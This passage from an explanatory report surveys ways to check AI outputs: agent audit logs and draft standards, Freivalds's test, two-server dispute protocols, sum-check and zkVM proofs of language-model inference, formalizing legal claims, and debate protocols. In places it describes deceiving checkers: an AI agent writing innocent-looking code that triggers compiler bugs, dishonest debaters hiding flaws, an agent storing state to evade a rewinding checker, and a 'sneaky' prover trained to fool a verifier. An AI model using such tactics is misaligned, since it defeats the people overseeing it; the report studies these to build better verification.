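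VET still requires trust in the notary and in the company that provides the model. If the company quietly substitutes a cheaper model, the notary will authenticate that model's reply. The proofs also don't establish that an output is recent, so a host can present an old one. The host can also run the agent ten times and publish only the answer it likes, which will still be authentic.

### Draft standards for agent records

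Several people have proposed standards for agent logs through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Birkholz and colleagues propose a common format for messages, tool calls and reasoning. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes another format. Emirdag proposes that an independent custodian hold the records of actions with serious consequences, such as payments and contracts. If the operator and the custodian collude, they can fabricate or suppress records without detection.

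Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want users, agents and outside services to keep separate records with shared identifiers. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket after the request goes through three agents, belonging to the user, a booking agency and an airline. Linked records could show which agent made the mistake. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the parties.

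All four drafts are individual submissions, not IETF standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them. The versions by Birkholz and colleagues, by Sharif, and by Emirdag expired between August and October 2026, and the one by Kühlewind and Birkholz expires in March 2027. Zhao and colleagues report that an IETF working group's draft on identity management for AI agents requires tamper-evident audit records, but that draft is also unfinished.

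The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses. Zhao and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A company could therefore keep extensive logs and still be unable to show that a person approved every email.

### Recording a proof and its checker

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, combine a record with a formal proof. In their scheme, an AI system supplies an answer with a proof that it complies with a published rule. The user then takes three steps:

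1. An independent checker confirms the proof.
2. Before acting on the answer, the user commits the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and a timestamp to an append-only ledger. The commitment fixes these items without revealing them.
3. If an auditor asks later, the user reveals the proof, and the auditor checks it against the ledger entry.

Recording the checker's version is useful because an outdated checker may have a known bug, as nanoda did when it accepted the false Collatz disproof. If every accepted proof came with this record, people could find those accepted by a faulty version and recheck them. The timestamp also prevents a user from acting first and finding a justification afterwards.

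Avni and colleagues demonstrate the scheme on tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. For taxes, the proof can show that the amount follows from the figures and the published rules, but not that the taxpayer declared all their income, because the scheme doesn't check whether the inputs are genuine. It also doesn't check whether the rule is right, and it doesn't cover answers written in ordinary prose.

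The ledger entry shows what the user relied on and when, and the proof provides the evidence that the answer is right. In general, a valid trace can show where an answer came from, but it shows that the answer is correct only if someone can check each recorded step.

An LRAT file is a trace of this kind, and a checker can test every line, so nobody needs to know who wrote it. For the three-entry log, a checker can redo the edit, rerun the tests and compare the results with the report. But if the agent had added "reviewed the change and found no security problems", the checker would have no fixed rule for testing that claim, and a signature would show only who vouched for it.

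## Can a long computation be checked without repeating it?

Replaying a log takes about as much computing power as the original run, so it doesn't help people who lack that power. They need a check that requires far less. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a language model, can be checked this way very simply.

### Freivalds's test

Suppose a server multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, calls the fastest known one impractical.

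In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test whether an n-by-n matrix C is the product of matrices A and B without multiplying A and B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of the three products takes n² multiplications. If C is right, the two results always match.

In this example, the last entry of C should be 50:

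```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 51
```

There are four possible choices of r:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

The test misses the error half the time, which is its highest miss rate for any matrices. If an entry of C is wrong by some amount e, and every random bit is fixed except the one that multiplies this entry, then switching that bit from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by e. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the bit's two values. Twenty independent trials miss an error with probability at most about one in a million. For n = 10,000, they take 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion.

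The server must not learn r before it sends C. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could fill the second column of C with anything.

### Two servers that disagree

Freivalds's test works only for matrix products. For other computations, a checker can give the same work to two servers and compare their answers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) gives a protocol that guarantees the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if the checker is too weak to redo the work.

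Suppose a program takes 2^30 steps, or about a billion, and the two servers report different results. Each server can compute a hash of the program's whole state after any step. The checker then narrows down the dispute:

1. The servers agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The checker asks both for the hash at the halfway point.
2. If the hashes differ, the checker keeps the first half. If they match, it keeps the second half. In both cases, the servers agree at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree at its end.
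3. The checker keeps halving. After 30 rounds, one step remains.
4. The checker runs that step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

An honest server can't lose, because it ran every step correctly, including the one the checker ends up with. But if both servers are dishonest and return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the checker accepts that answer. If they return different wrong answers, the checker exposes one and accepts the other. Hiring two servers from the same company is therefore poor protection.

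Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, have adopted this approach, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to neural networks. Its protocol finds the training step where two servers diverged, then the single operation within that step where they diverged, such as one matrix product. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

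As with replay, honest servers must get bit-identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote operations that add numbers in the same order on any hardware. These operations slowed a small Llama model by around 60%. They put the total overhead, including the second server, at less than ten times the original computation.

### The sum-check protocol

Even without a second server to expose a false answer, the checker can catch one by asking random questions, provided the computation can be written in terms of polynomials. Most methods that do this rely on the *sum-check protocol*.

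The prover's claim is that a known polynomial g in v variables adds up to H when each variable takes the values 0 and 1:

H = Σ g(x₁, x₂, …, x_v)

With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. The protocol goes like this:

1. The prover sends H and a polynomial s₁ in the single variable x₁. An honest prover gets s₁ by adding up g over all the other variables.
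2. The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = H and that the degree of s₁ isn't too high. It then sends back a random number r₁.
3. The prover must now show that s₁(r₁) is the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, x_v) over the remaining variables. This is the same kind of claim with one variable fewer, so they repeat the first two steps.
4. After v rounds, every variable has a random value. The checker computes g(r₁, …, r_v) itself and compares it with the value of the prover's last polynomial.

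For example, let g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy, modulo 11. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the correct sum is 9. The table shows an honest prover and one that claims the sum is 10, with the random choices x = 5 and y = 2:

| | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 9 | 10 |
| First polynomial | 5x + 2 | 6x + 2 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
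| Its value at x = 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Second polynomial | 6y + 5 | 2y + 4 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Its value at y = 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Correct value of g(5, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

The cheating prover passes every check except the last. To make the false sum add up, it has to send a wrong first polynomial, which equals the correct one only at x = 0. Any other x leaves it with another false claim, and its second polynomial equals the correct one only at y = 8.

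In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. A cheating prover therefore succeeds with probability at most

(number of variables × degree) ÷ field size

where the degree is the highest power of any single variable. In the example, this is 2 × 1 ÷ 11, or about 18%. Thaler gives typical field sizes of 2^128 to 2^256. With 30 variables, degree 2 and a field of size 2^128, the chance is less than one in 10^36, however much computing power the prover has. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) contains a formal proof of a bound of this kind.

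### From one sum to a whole program

In their 2008 paper *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum showed how to use the sum-check protocol on an entire computation. Earlier general methods required provers with unrealistic amounts of computing power. The "Muggles" in the title, a word for people without magic, are provers with realistic computing power.

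Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit, with layers of gates that each add or multiply two values from the layer below. Let W_i(z) be the value of gate z in layer i, counting down from the output. Then

W_i(z) = Σ [add_i(z, b, c) · (W_{i+1}(b) + W_{i+1}(c)) + mult_i(z, b, c) · W_{i+1}(b) · W_{i+1}(c)]

The sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in the layer below. The function add_i is 1 if gate z adds the values of b and c, and 0 otherwise, and mult_i does the same for multiplication, so all but one of the terms are zero. Even a single addition is written as this long sum because the sum-check protocol needs that form. If the gates have binary labels, the sum runs over variables that are 0 or 1, and polynomials can extend the functions to other values.

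The prover first states the output. One run of the sum-check protocol reduces that claim to one about the layer below, evaluated at random points. The prover and checker then combine the points into one through a further exchange, and repeat the process for each layer until they reach the inputs, which the checker already has.

In *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, Thaler (2017) works out how much work the checker and prover must do. For a circuit with 100 layers of about a million gates each, the checker goes through around 4,000 short rounds instead of evaluating 100 million gates. The prover does only modestly more work than it would take to run the circuit. But the circuit's wiring must be regular enough for the checker to work with it without looking at every gate.

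### Proofs that anyone can check later

A protocol with thousands of rounds is inconvenient, and other people can't rely on its transcript, because the prover and checker could have agreed on the random numbers in advance. The standard remedy is the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, in which the prover replaces each random number with a hash of everything it has sent so far. The prover can't tailor a polynomial to the number, because changing the polynomial changes the hash.

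But the prover can keep trying different polynomials until one passes the check by luck. In the example modulo 11, this would take only a few attempts. Practical systems make each attempt so unlikely to succeed that retrying is hopeless.

The prover also *commits* to its data, such as a model's weights and intermediate values, by publishing a short hash-like value at the start. It can then prove what a committed polynomial equals at a given point without sending all the data. The result is a *succinct proof*, a single file that anyone can check. Such a proof is usually sound only against provers that can't break the underlying cryptography. A proof that also reveals nothing except that the claim is true is a *zero-knowledge* proof, which lets a company prove something about a model without publishing the weights.

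A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) has one circuit for a simple processor, so programmers no longer have to write a special circuit for each computation. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes the usual workflow. A developer writes a program in an ordinary language, almost always Rust, and compiles it. The zkVM runs the compiled program, records every instruction and memory access, and turns this trace into a proof. A checker needs only the proof, the public inputs and outputs, and an identifier for the compiled program.

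The proof covers only the compiled program, not the source code, so a compiler bug can lead to a valid proof of the wrong computation. Tan and colleagues had an AI agent write innocent-looking changes that trigger known compiler bugs. In one example, a photo editor's source code correctly darkens an image, but the compiled program returns the image unchanged, and the zkVM would prove that result. Such cases seem to arise rarely by accident, since none of the existing programs they tested gave a different output because of a known bug. The proof system can have bugs too. In September 2026, one led to a forged withdrawal that cost the payment protocol Payy about $1.9 million.

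zkVMs are already fast enough to keep up with Ethereum, which adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. According to EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026), ZKsync used one graphics processor (GPU) to prove 7,200 consecutive blocks, about a day's worth, and 99% took less than 10 seconds. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a trial on a test network that had produced more than 36,000 proofs with 16 GPUs. The computers that validate the blocks still rerun the transactions, though.

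### Proving what a language model did

Running a language model involves far more arithmetic, but much of it suits these methods. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the sum-check protocol applies directly. For functions that are awkward to write as polynomials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

The overhead of cryptographic proofs has fallen sharply. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 times or more. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving language-model inference, reports proving a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, on one GPU in 92.5 seconds. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents.

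*DiFR* (2025) cites an older, slower system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from the much smaller LLaMA-2-7B. Speed still depends heavily on software and hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, took 104 seconds on a CPU.

*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) measured just one block of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The table compares its results with Sable's and with those of zkLLM, a system from 2024, as listed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026):

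| What the prover ran | Source | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model with zkLLM, 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues | 803 s | Under 200 kB | Not listed |
| One transformer block | *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* | 41 s | 19 kB | 0.18 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | Solberg | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |

Checking a computation can take longer than repeating it. Rerunning the transformer block took 0.09 seconds, half as long as checking its proof. Sable's figures imply that a GPU could rerun the 4,096 tokens in about two seconds. But the 19-second check runs on a single CPU core and doesn't require the model's weights, so an auditor with an ordinary computer can do it.

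Xia and colleagues explain why proving still takes so much computation. GPUs are fastest at low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic in a finite field. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the weights. For a 16,384-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers.

Another drawback of exact arithmetic is that the proof doesn't cover the original model. Sable replaces the model's floating-point calculations with integer ones, and the proof applies to that version. The integer version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the integer versions' benchmark scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'. A provider that wants to use such proofs must therefore serve the integer version to its customers.

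Sable's proofs also leak some information about a model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. It proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, with proofs of 18.8 MB. Anthropic has proved the protocol sound in Lean but has only tested the programs that implement it. By default, each FlashProve proof confirms only one output token, whereas a Sable proof covers a whole reply, including any random choices.

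Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that gives up some certainty to cut the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The server commits to the output of every neuron. The checker picks a random neuron in the last layer and recomputes its output from the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons and does the same, layer by layer, back to the input.

Checking single neurons at random didn't work well because when a server substitutes another model, the discrepancies tend to appear only in late layers. Following a path to the input caught every substitution of a very different model in the experiments. It also caught records forged with several natural strategies, but that doesn't prove that a cleverer forgery would fail. Path checking seems good enough for routine audits of providers with a reputation or a deposit to lose, but not for a single high-stakes decision.

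### A correct run can give a wrong answer

All these methods show that a particular program or model produced a particular output. This is useful to customers who suspect that a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper model. A proof tied to a public commitment to the weights can detect such a switch, but the notary in VET can't.

But like replay, a proof of inference shows only that the model gave an answer, not that the answer is correct. If someone asks a model whether 2^67 − 1 is prime and the model answers yes, the proof will still be valid, even though Cole's factors show that the number is composite.

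A proof of execution is more useful when the program is very unlikely to give a wrong answer, as with a verified proof checker. Con-ron is written in Rust, so a zkVM could in principle run it and produce a short proof that it accepted the Riemann export. People could then confirm the result without downloading 62 GB, though proving such a long run would take much more work than proving an Ethereum block.

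Even a correct program may depend on information from outside the computation, such as a physician's opinion or a laboratory result. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) note in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can efficiently check every computation of this kind without further assumptions, such as an honest opponent or trusted signatures on the outside information.

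## Why is it hard to check ordinary language in this way?

A physician's opinion is evidence from outside the computation, and most claims in ordinary language rest on evidence of this sort. Suppose an AI model reads a company's files and reports that "the supplier breached the contract because delivery was unreasonably late". One way to write this in Lean is:

```
theorem breach (Delivery : Type)
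    (UnreasonablyLate Breach : Delivery → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ d, UnreasonablyLate d → Breach d)
    (d : Delivery) (late : UnreasonablyLate d) : Breach d :=
  rule d late
```

Here `rule` is the assumption that every unreasonably late delivery is a breach, and `late` is the assumption that this delivery, d, was unreasonably late. The proof applies the rule to d, and the kernel accepts the proof.

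The kernel has checked the inference: anyone who accepts both assumptions must accept that there was a breach. This is useful, because people and AI models often get inferences wrong. If the model had argued in the other direction, from a breach to a late delivery, the kernel would have rejected the proof. (A supplier can also breach a contract by sending the wrong goods.)

But the kernel doesn't check whether the assumptions are true. They are part of the theorem's statement, so `#print axioms` doesn't list them. The names make no difference to the kernel either, so the same proof would pass if someone replaced `UnreasonablyLate` with `Purple` throughout.

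A more detailed translation lets the checker verify more. Suppose the goods were due on March 1, and the translation defines a delay of more than 14 days as unreasonable. The checker can then work out that a delivery on March 20 was 19 days late and therefore a breach. It still can't establish that the goods arrived on March 20, or that 14 days is the right limit.

### Four obstacles

Many English sentences have no single agreed formal meaning. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or other, or that they all read the same one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate translation. Under Ryanair's refund policy, passengers may get a refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late, but An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*,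 couldn't tell whether this includes passengers who travelled anyway. The Lean version of the contract claim turns "because" into a rule about all deliveries, which may be more than the writer meant.

Other claims have a clear meaning but depend on facts about the world. No proof can show when a lorry arrived, and a signed delivery note shows only who vouched for the date. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks whether the diagnoses in an AI-written radiology report follow from the findings in the same report. If the model reports a shadow that isn't in the scan, a diagnosis based on it can still pass. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) translate each step of a model's reasoning into logic and identify the premises it relies on, so people can at least see what they still have to check.

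Some concepts have boundaries that nobody has settled. Three days may be unreasonably late for fresh fish but normal for a ship's engine. This differs from ambiguity because someone who writes "every student read a book" can say which meaning they intended, while the people who drafted the contract may have no answer for a case they never imagined. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that interpreting a contract takes human judgement, in the worst case that of a judge in court. A 14-day limit makes the claim checkable by replacing the contract's concept of lateness with a different one.

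Finally, many arguments weigh evidence instead of deducing a conclusion. A sensible person might decide that the delay was reasonable on learning that a strike closed the port, or that the buyer changed the order at the last minute. But a deductive proof stays valid however many premises someone adds, so the same proof still passes with "there was a strike" among the Lean theorem's assumptions. For the strike to have any effect, someone has to write an exception into the rule. An argument can also use probabilities, and a checker can verify the arithmetic, but the probabilities are then premises that somebody has to judge.

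### Mathematics in ordinary language

Mathematics avoids most of these problems even when people write it in English. Its terms have agreed definitions, its premises don't depend on what happened at a port, and its proofs are deductive. The main remaining task is translation, and Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, show how well this works for students with no knowledge of Lean. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one, and LeanSide processes it in four stages:

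1. A pre-processor works out what unclear words refer to, whether each sentence claims something or only introduces notation, and which earlier facts each claim relies on. It then splits the proof into small steps.
2. A scaffolder turns each claim into a Lean statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
3. A prover tries to prove each statement. If it succeeds with all of them, it tries to combine them into a proof of the whole problem.
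4. An informalizer translates the Lean statements and any error messages back into English. It doesn't see the student's text, so the student can compare what they wrote with what Lean checked.

All four stages use language models, but a step counts as verified only if Lean accepts its proof. Guo and colleagues used LeanSide in an undergraduate linear algebra course and studied 23 sessions closely. The students submitted 137 proofs, and people who knew the course judged 56 of them fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of these as containing an error and four as incomplete, and accepted the other 41 (73%). It very rarely accepted a proof that was wrong or incomplete.

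LeanSide is far from complete, in the sense used for other checkers. To keep it fast and cheap, Guo and colleagues used quick models supported by a library of prepared lemmas, and a student's unusual approach could need a lemma that the library lacked. Students also left out details that a human reader would infer. For example, a student might write P = UΣV without saying that these were matrices, and LeanSide could treat them as ordinary numbers. Stronger models would probably fix many of these failures.

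Unfaithful translation is more worrying, and it was much more common for incorrect steps. LeanSide mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices with incompatible sizes. The statement didn't compile in Lean, so the scaffolder kept editing it until it did, and corrected the student's mistake in the process, as ChatGPT did with the wrong factorization.

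Students often noticed such corrections and learned from them. In three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because LeanSide had marked the step green and they were looking at the steps with error messages. Another student found that Lean had accepted a step only because both sides equaled 0, not for the reason the student had in mind. LeanSide also accepted one incorrect step because it misclassified the step as a repetition of a known fact, and it doesn't check such repetitions.

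### Policies, tax forms and laws

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which applies the same idea to company policies. It first translates a policy into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, three language models each translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, and an SMT solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the rules. By default, the service approves the answer only if all three translations agree.

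An and colleagues illustrate this with an invented park that charges $50, with a low-season price, a discount for seniors, a processing fee, a tax, and credits that visitors can buy for 60 cents on the dollar. A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough to get in during the low season. The solver finds that it is enough if the senior buys $15 of credit for $9, which brings the total to $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

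The service did less well on a larger test with 563 answers about real documents, each checked three times. Some answers were correct, while others were wrong or left out a necessary condition:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Bad answers approved (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 169 | 10 |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three AI judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 |
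| One AI judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 |

An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4% for the version with three translations. They define this as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. That version approved 179 answers, of which 10, or 5.6%, were bad. The judge with extended thinking had a slightly higher share of bad approvals, 7.3%, but approved almost four times as many correct answers. The service does have advantages, such as showing the rules behind a verdict or a case in which the answer would be wrong.

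These tests used automatic translations of the documents that no person had corrected. In a test with 62 answers, several hours of human work on the Ryanair policy raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced bad approvals from two to zero. Some of this work dealt with exceptions. The policy first rules out refunds for people who don't travel on a flight that operated, but a later section makes exceptions, for instance when the airline denied them boarding. The automatic translation had turned both passages into absolute rules, which contradicted each other.

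FOL-Proof checks the translation step. It parses a sentence with a hand-built grammar of English, lists the logical readings the grammar allows, and uses an SMT solver to test whether a model's translation is equivalent to one of them. If it can't complete the analysis, it abstains. It was right every time on a test of 2,000 long sentences, half paired with correct translations and half with translations containing a single deliberate error. The best AI judge accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but also half of the incorrect ones. The judges and translators were all small models, and the translators got only 23.1% of these sentences right.

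When FOL-Proof checked the models' own translations, it accepted ten that didn't match the reference. Five of these took a sentence like "some dog does not bark" to mean that no dog barks. The grammar allows this reading, but speakers rarely intend it. FOL-Proof therefore shows only that a translation is a possible reading of the sentence, which may not be the one the writer meant. A reasoning program that used only approved translations got every answer right, but it could answer only 25.5% to 70.2% of the questions in three standard test sets. For the contract claim, FOL-Proof might confirm the structure of the translation, but "unreasonably late" would remain an undefined name.

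Tax forms are among the easiest legal texts to translate, because they tell ordinary taxpayers what to calculate, box by box. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had AI models turn 26 US forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. In one pass, GPT-6 wrote programs that got 95% of the test returns for 2025 completely right, while Claude Opus 5.5's programs got 52.5% right. After GPT-6 repaired its programs using worked examples, they got all the test returns right, including ones written by accountants that GPT-6 had not seen.

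Even so, the test returns exercised only about 73% of the programs' branches. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 boxes from Opus's version and used Claude Code to compare them with a reference program. Claude Code proved 43 equivalent and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of the differences came from mistakes by Opus, and the seventh came from a mistake in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. A proof of equivalence shows that a program is correct only if the reference is correct, and most policies have no reference program.

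When there is no correct formal version to compare against, a common test is to translate the formal version back into English and compare it with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that this found 26 of the 31 errors left in translated rules about who may use which data. In most of the errors it missed, the translation dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett also translate the English version into logic again and test whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tried this on two Texas legal codes. Clark and Katz note, however, that a model that makes the same mistake in both directions will pass such a test.

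*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attempts to verify AI agents' plans, found that models usually write well-formed logic, but that no study of open-ended tasks had reported logic with the wrong meaning less than 10% of the time. Higher scores tend to come from cleaner sentences. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a translation system that reached 96.4% and 100% on two test sets, but only after its developers had found ambiguities and inconsistencies in existing benchmarks and removed 48.43% of the data. Ordinary contracts and policies still contain ambiguous sentences.

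### When a step needs human judgement

If no formal translation captures a concept, people can judge whether it applies while a program checks the rest. Suppose an AI model reviews a contract with 1,000 clauses, and only a lawyer can decide whether a clause is acceptable. Theorists treat the lawyer as an oracle. The review is then an ordinary program that can also ask the lawyer questions, and the answers count as correct by definition. The aim is to check the program's result while asking the lawyer far fewer than 1,000 questions.

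The efficient proofs used for long computations don't carry over directly to ordinary language. The sum-check protocol evaluates polynomials at random numbers, but nobody has a formula for the lawyer's judgments, and the lawyer can't sensibly judge a clause whose yes-or-no facts have been replaced with numbers like 5 and 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about the power of interactive proofs are false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle.

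Some claims cannot be checked by any efficient protocol with a single prover. For example, the claim that all 1,000 clauses are acceptable is false if even one is bad. If the prover lies about that one clause, a random check of 100 clauses will miss it nine times in ten. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, credit the general proof of this limit to a 2025 paper by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

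A second prover solves this problem if it can and does point to the bad clause. In the debate protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI model argues that the answer is yes and another argues that it is no. As with two servers that disagree about a computation, the checker only has to resolve a small part of the dispute. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is, and the honest model does only slightly more work than the task itself requires.

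The guarantee holds only if one of the models argues for the right answer and both can predict how people would judge each step. The reasoning must also consist of steps that people could assess with enough time and care. Chen and colleagues add that a dishonest debater may be able to construct an argument with a flaw that is very hard for its opponent to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved one of their main theorems in Lean but didn't test the protocols on AI models. They cite experiments in which debates helped judges with reading comprehension, but those experiments tested debate in general, not these protocols.

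### Protocols with one prover

Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that a small fraction of wrong answers from the oracle can't change the result. Suppose a model claims that most of 1,000 customer complaints are about late delivery, but a person who read them all would count 300. To support the claim, the prover has to misreport at least 201 complaints. A random sample of 21 complaints will include at least one of the misreported ones more than 99% of the time.

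Roughly, the prover lists every question for the oracle with its answer, and proves that the program would reach the claimed result from those answers. This proof involves no human judgement, so existing proof methods work. The checker then asks the real oracle a few of the questions. Much of the mathematics is about preventing the prover from changing its list after it learns which questions the checker has chosen.

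The contract review isn't robust, because one bad clause can change the result. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against individual mistakes but doesn't help much here. If five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses, the prover may need only three false answers out of 5,000 to hide a bad clause. A random sample would need about 1,530 answers to have a two-in-three chance of including a false one, more than the 1,000 needed to ask one lawyer about every clause.

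Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial. It needs only one question to the oracle and doesn't require robustness. They suggest using it for databases, since any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but there is no known way to do this for a lawyer's answers. They prove both results but report no experiments.

Guan and colleagues also assume a robust computation, but their checker rewinds the AI model between questions. It asks about one entry, restores the model to its earlier state, and asks about another, so the model can't change its answers depending on the other questions. This fails if the model can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind, which may be possible for an agent that can save a file or send a message to another agent.

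Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with an image classifier as the oracle instead of a person. The classifier identified handwritten digits from six pixels. The checker needed a median of about 76 questions on computations that consulted the classifier up to 67 million times. Checking the largest computation took an eighth of the time that running it directly would have taken. The experiment shows that the protocol can be practical for a suitable computation, but it doesn't show how many tasks that rely on human judgement are robust.

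Another approach is to have the oracle sign its answers. Chiesa and colleagues consider a company that wants to prove that a secret drug candidate has passed a laboratory test. A business partner would need a sample to repeat the test, and the sample would reveal the molecule's structure. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, even if the checker may take as long as the original computation, no protocol can in general check such claims while keeping the data secret, and debate doesn't help either.

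If the laboratory signs its results, however, the company can give a short proof that the signed results support its claim, without revealing the molecule. This works even when the computation isn't robust. A signature is enough because the protocol defines the right answer as whatever the laboratory reports, so the proof is still valid if the laboratory signs a mistaken result. These guarantees are also only theorems.

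All of these protocols assume that the oracle's answers are right. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who questions an AI model and sometimes makes mistakes in checking its replies. The person accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. Suppose each check has at most a 50% chance of passing a false claim, including through the person's mistakes, and a 98% chance of passing a true one. Seven checks let through fewer than 1% of false claims and accept about 87% of true ones. With 20 checks, a false claim has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, but the person accepts only about 67% of true claims.

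Someone has to supply these percentages for each kind of task, and they can be unfavourable. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates one, checking one requirement at random reveals the violation only 1% of the time. The model also excludes statements that are neither definitely true nor definitely false, and "delivery was unreasonably late" may well be one of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this by having one AI model question another on two sets of difficult exam questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the results don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

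### A checker that learns

Another option is to train an AI model as the checker, so that nobody has to formalize the claim. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics problems written in English. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

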